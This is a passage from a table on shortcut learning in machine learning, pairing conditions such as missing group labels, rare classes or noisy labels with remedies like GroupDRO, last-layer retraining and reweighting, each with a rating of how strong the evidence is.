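| No training example conflicts with the shortcut | New or edited examples, since reweighting and ensembles have nothing to learn from | Strong: theory and experiments on text and images agree |
| A program can change the shortcut and nothing else | Edited examples, even over methods with group labels | Moderate: one 2026 paper, mostly on images assembled from parts |
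| Only a generative model can make the edits | Group labels with GroupDRO or last-layer retraining, if the labels exist | Moderate for images, where the edits often failed; weak for text |
| Group labels exist and every group has some examples | Group balancing or last-layer retraining first, then GroupDRO | Strong on the standard benchmarks, though GroupDRO was clearly better on MNLI |
| No group labels, and some classes are rare | Equal sampling of classes, tuned by worst-class accuracy | Moderate: the benchmarks tie rare groups to rare classes |
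| The shortcut is in most examples | Reweighting or a product of experts over deleting those examples | Moderate: one small artificial task, plus two failures of deletion on MNLI |
| The shortcut is right only slightly more often than chance | Ordinary training | Moderate: similar thresholds in text and images, but they vary by dataset |
| There are several shortcuts | Treating them together and reporting every group | Strong that fixing one can worsen some groups; moderate for any particular remedy |
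| Many labels are wrong | No clear winner; checking the labels before giving hard examples more weight | Weak: one small task and one experiment with implausible scores |
| The model can't learn the task even without the shortcut | A better base model or more data on the task | Moderate: two artificial tasks, with support from larger models |
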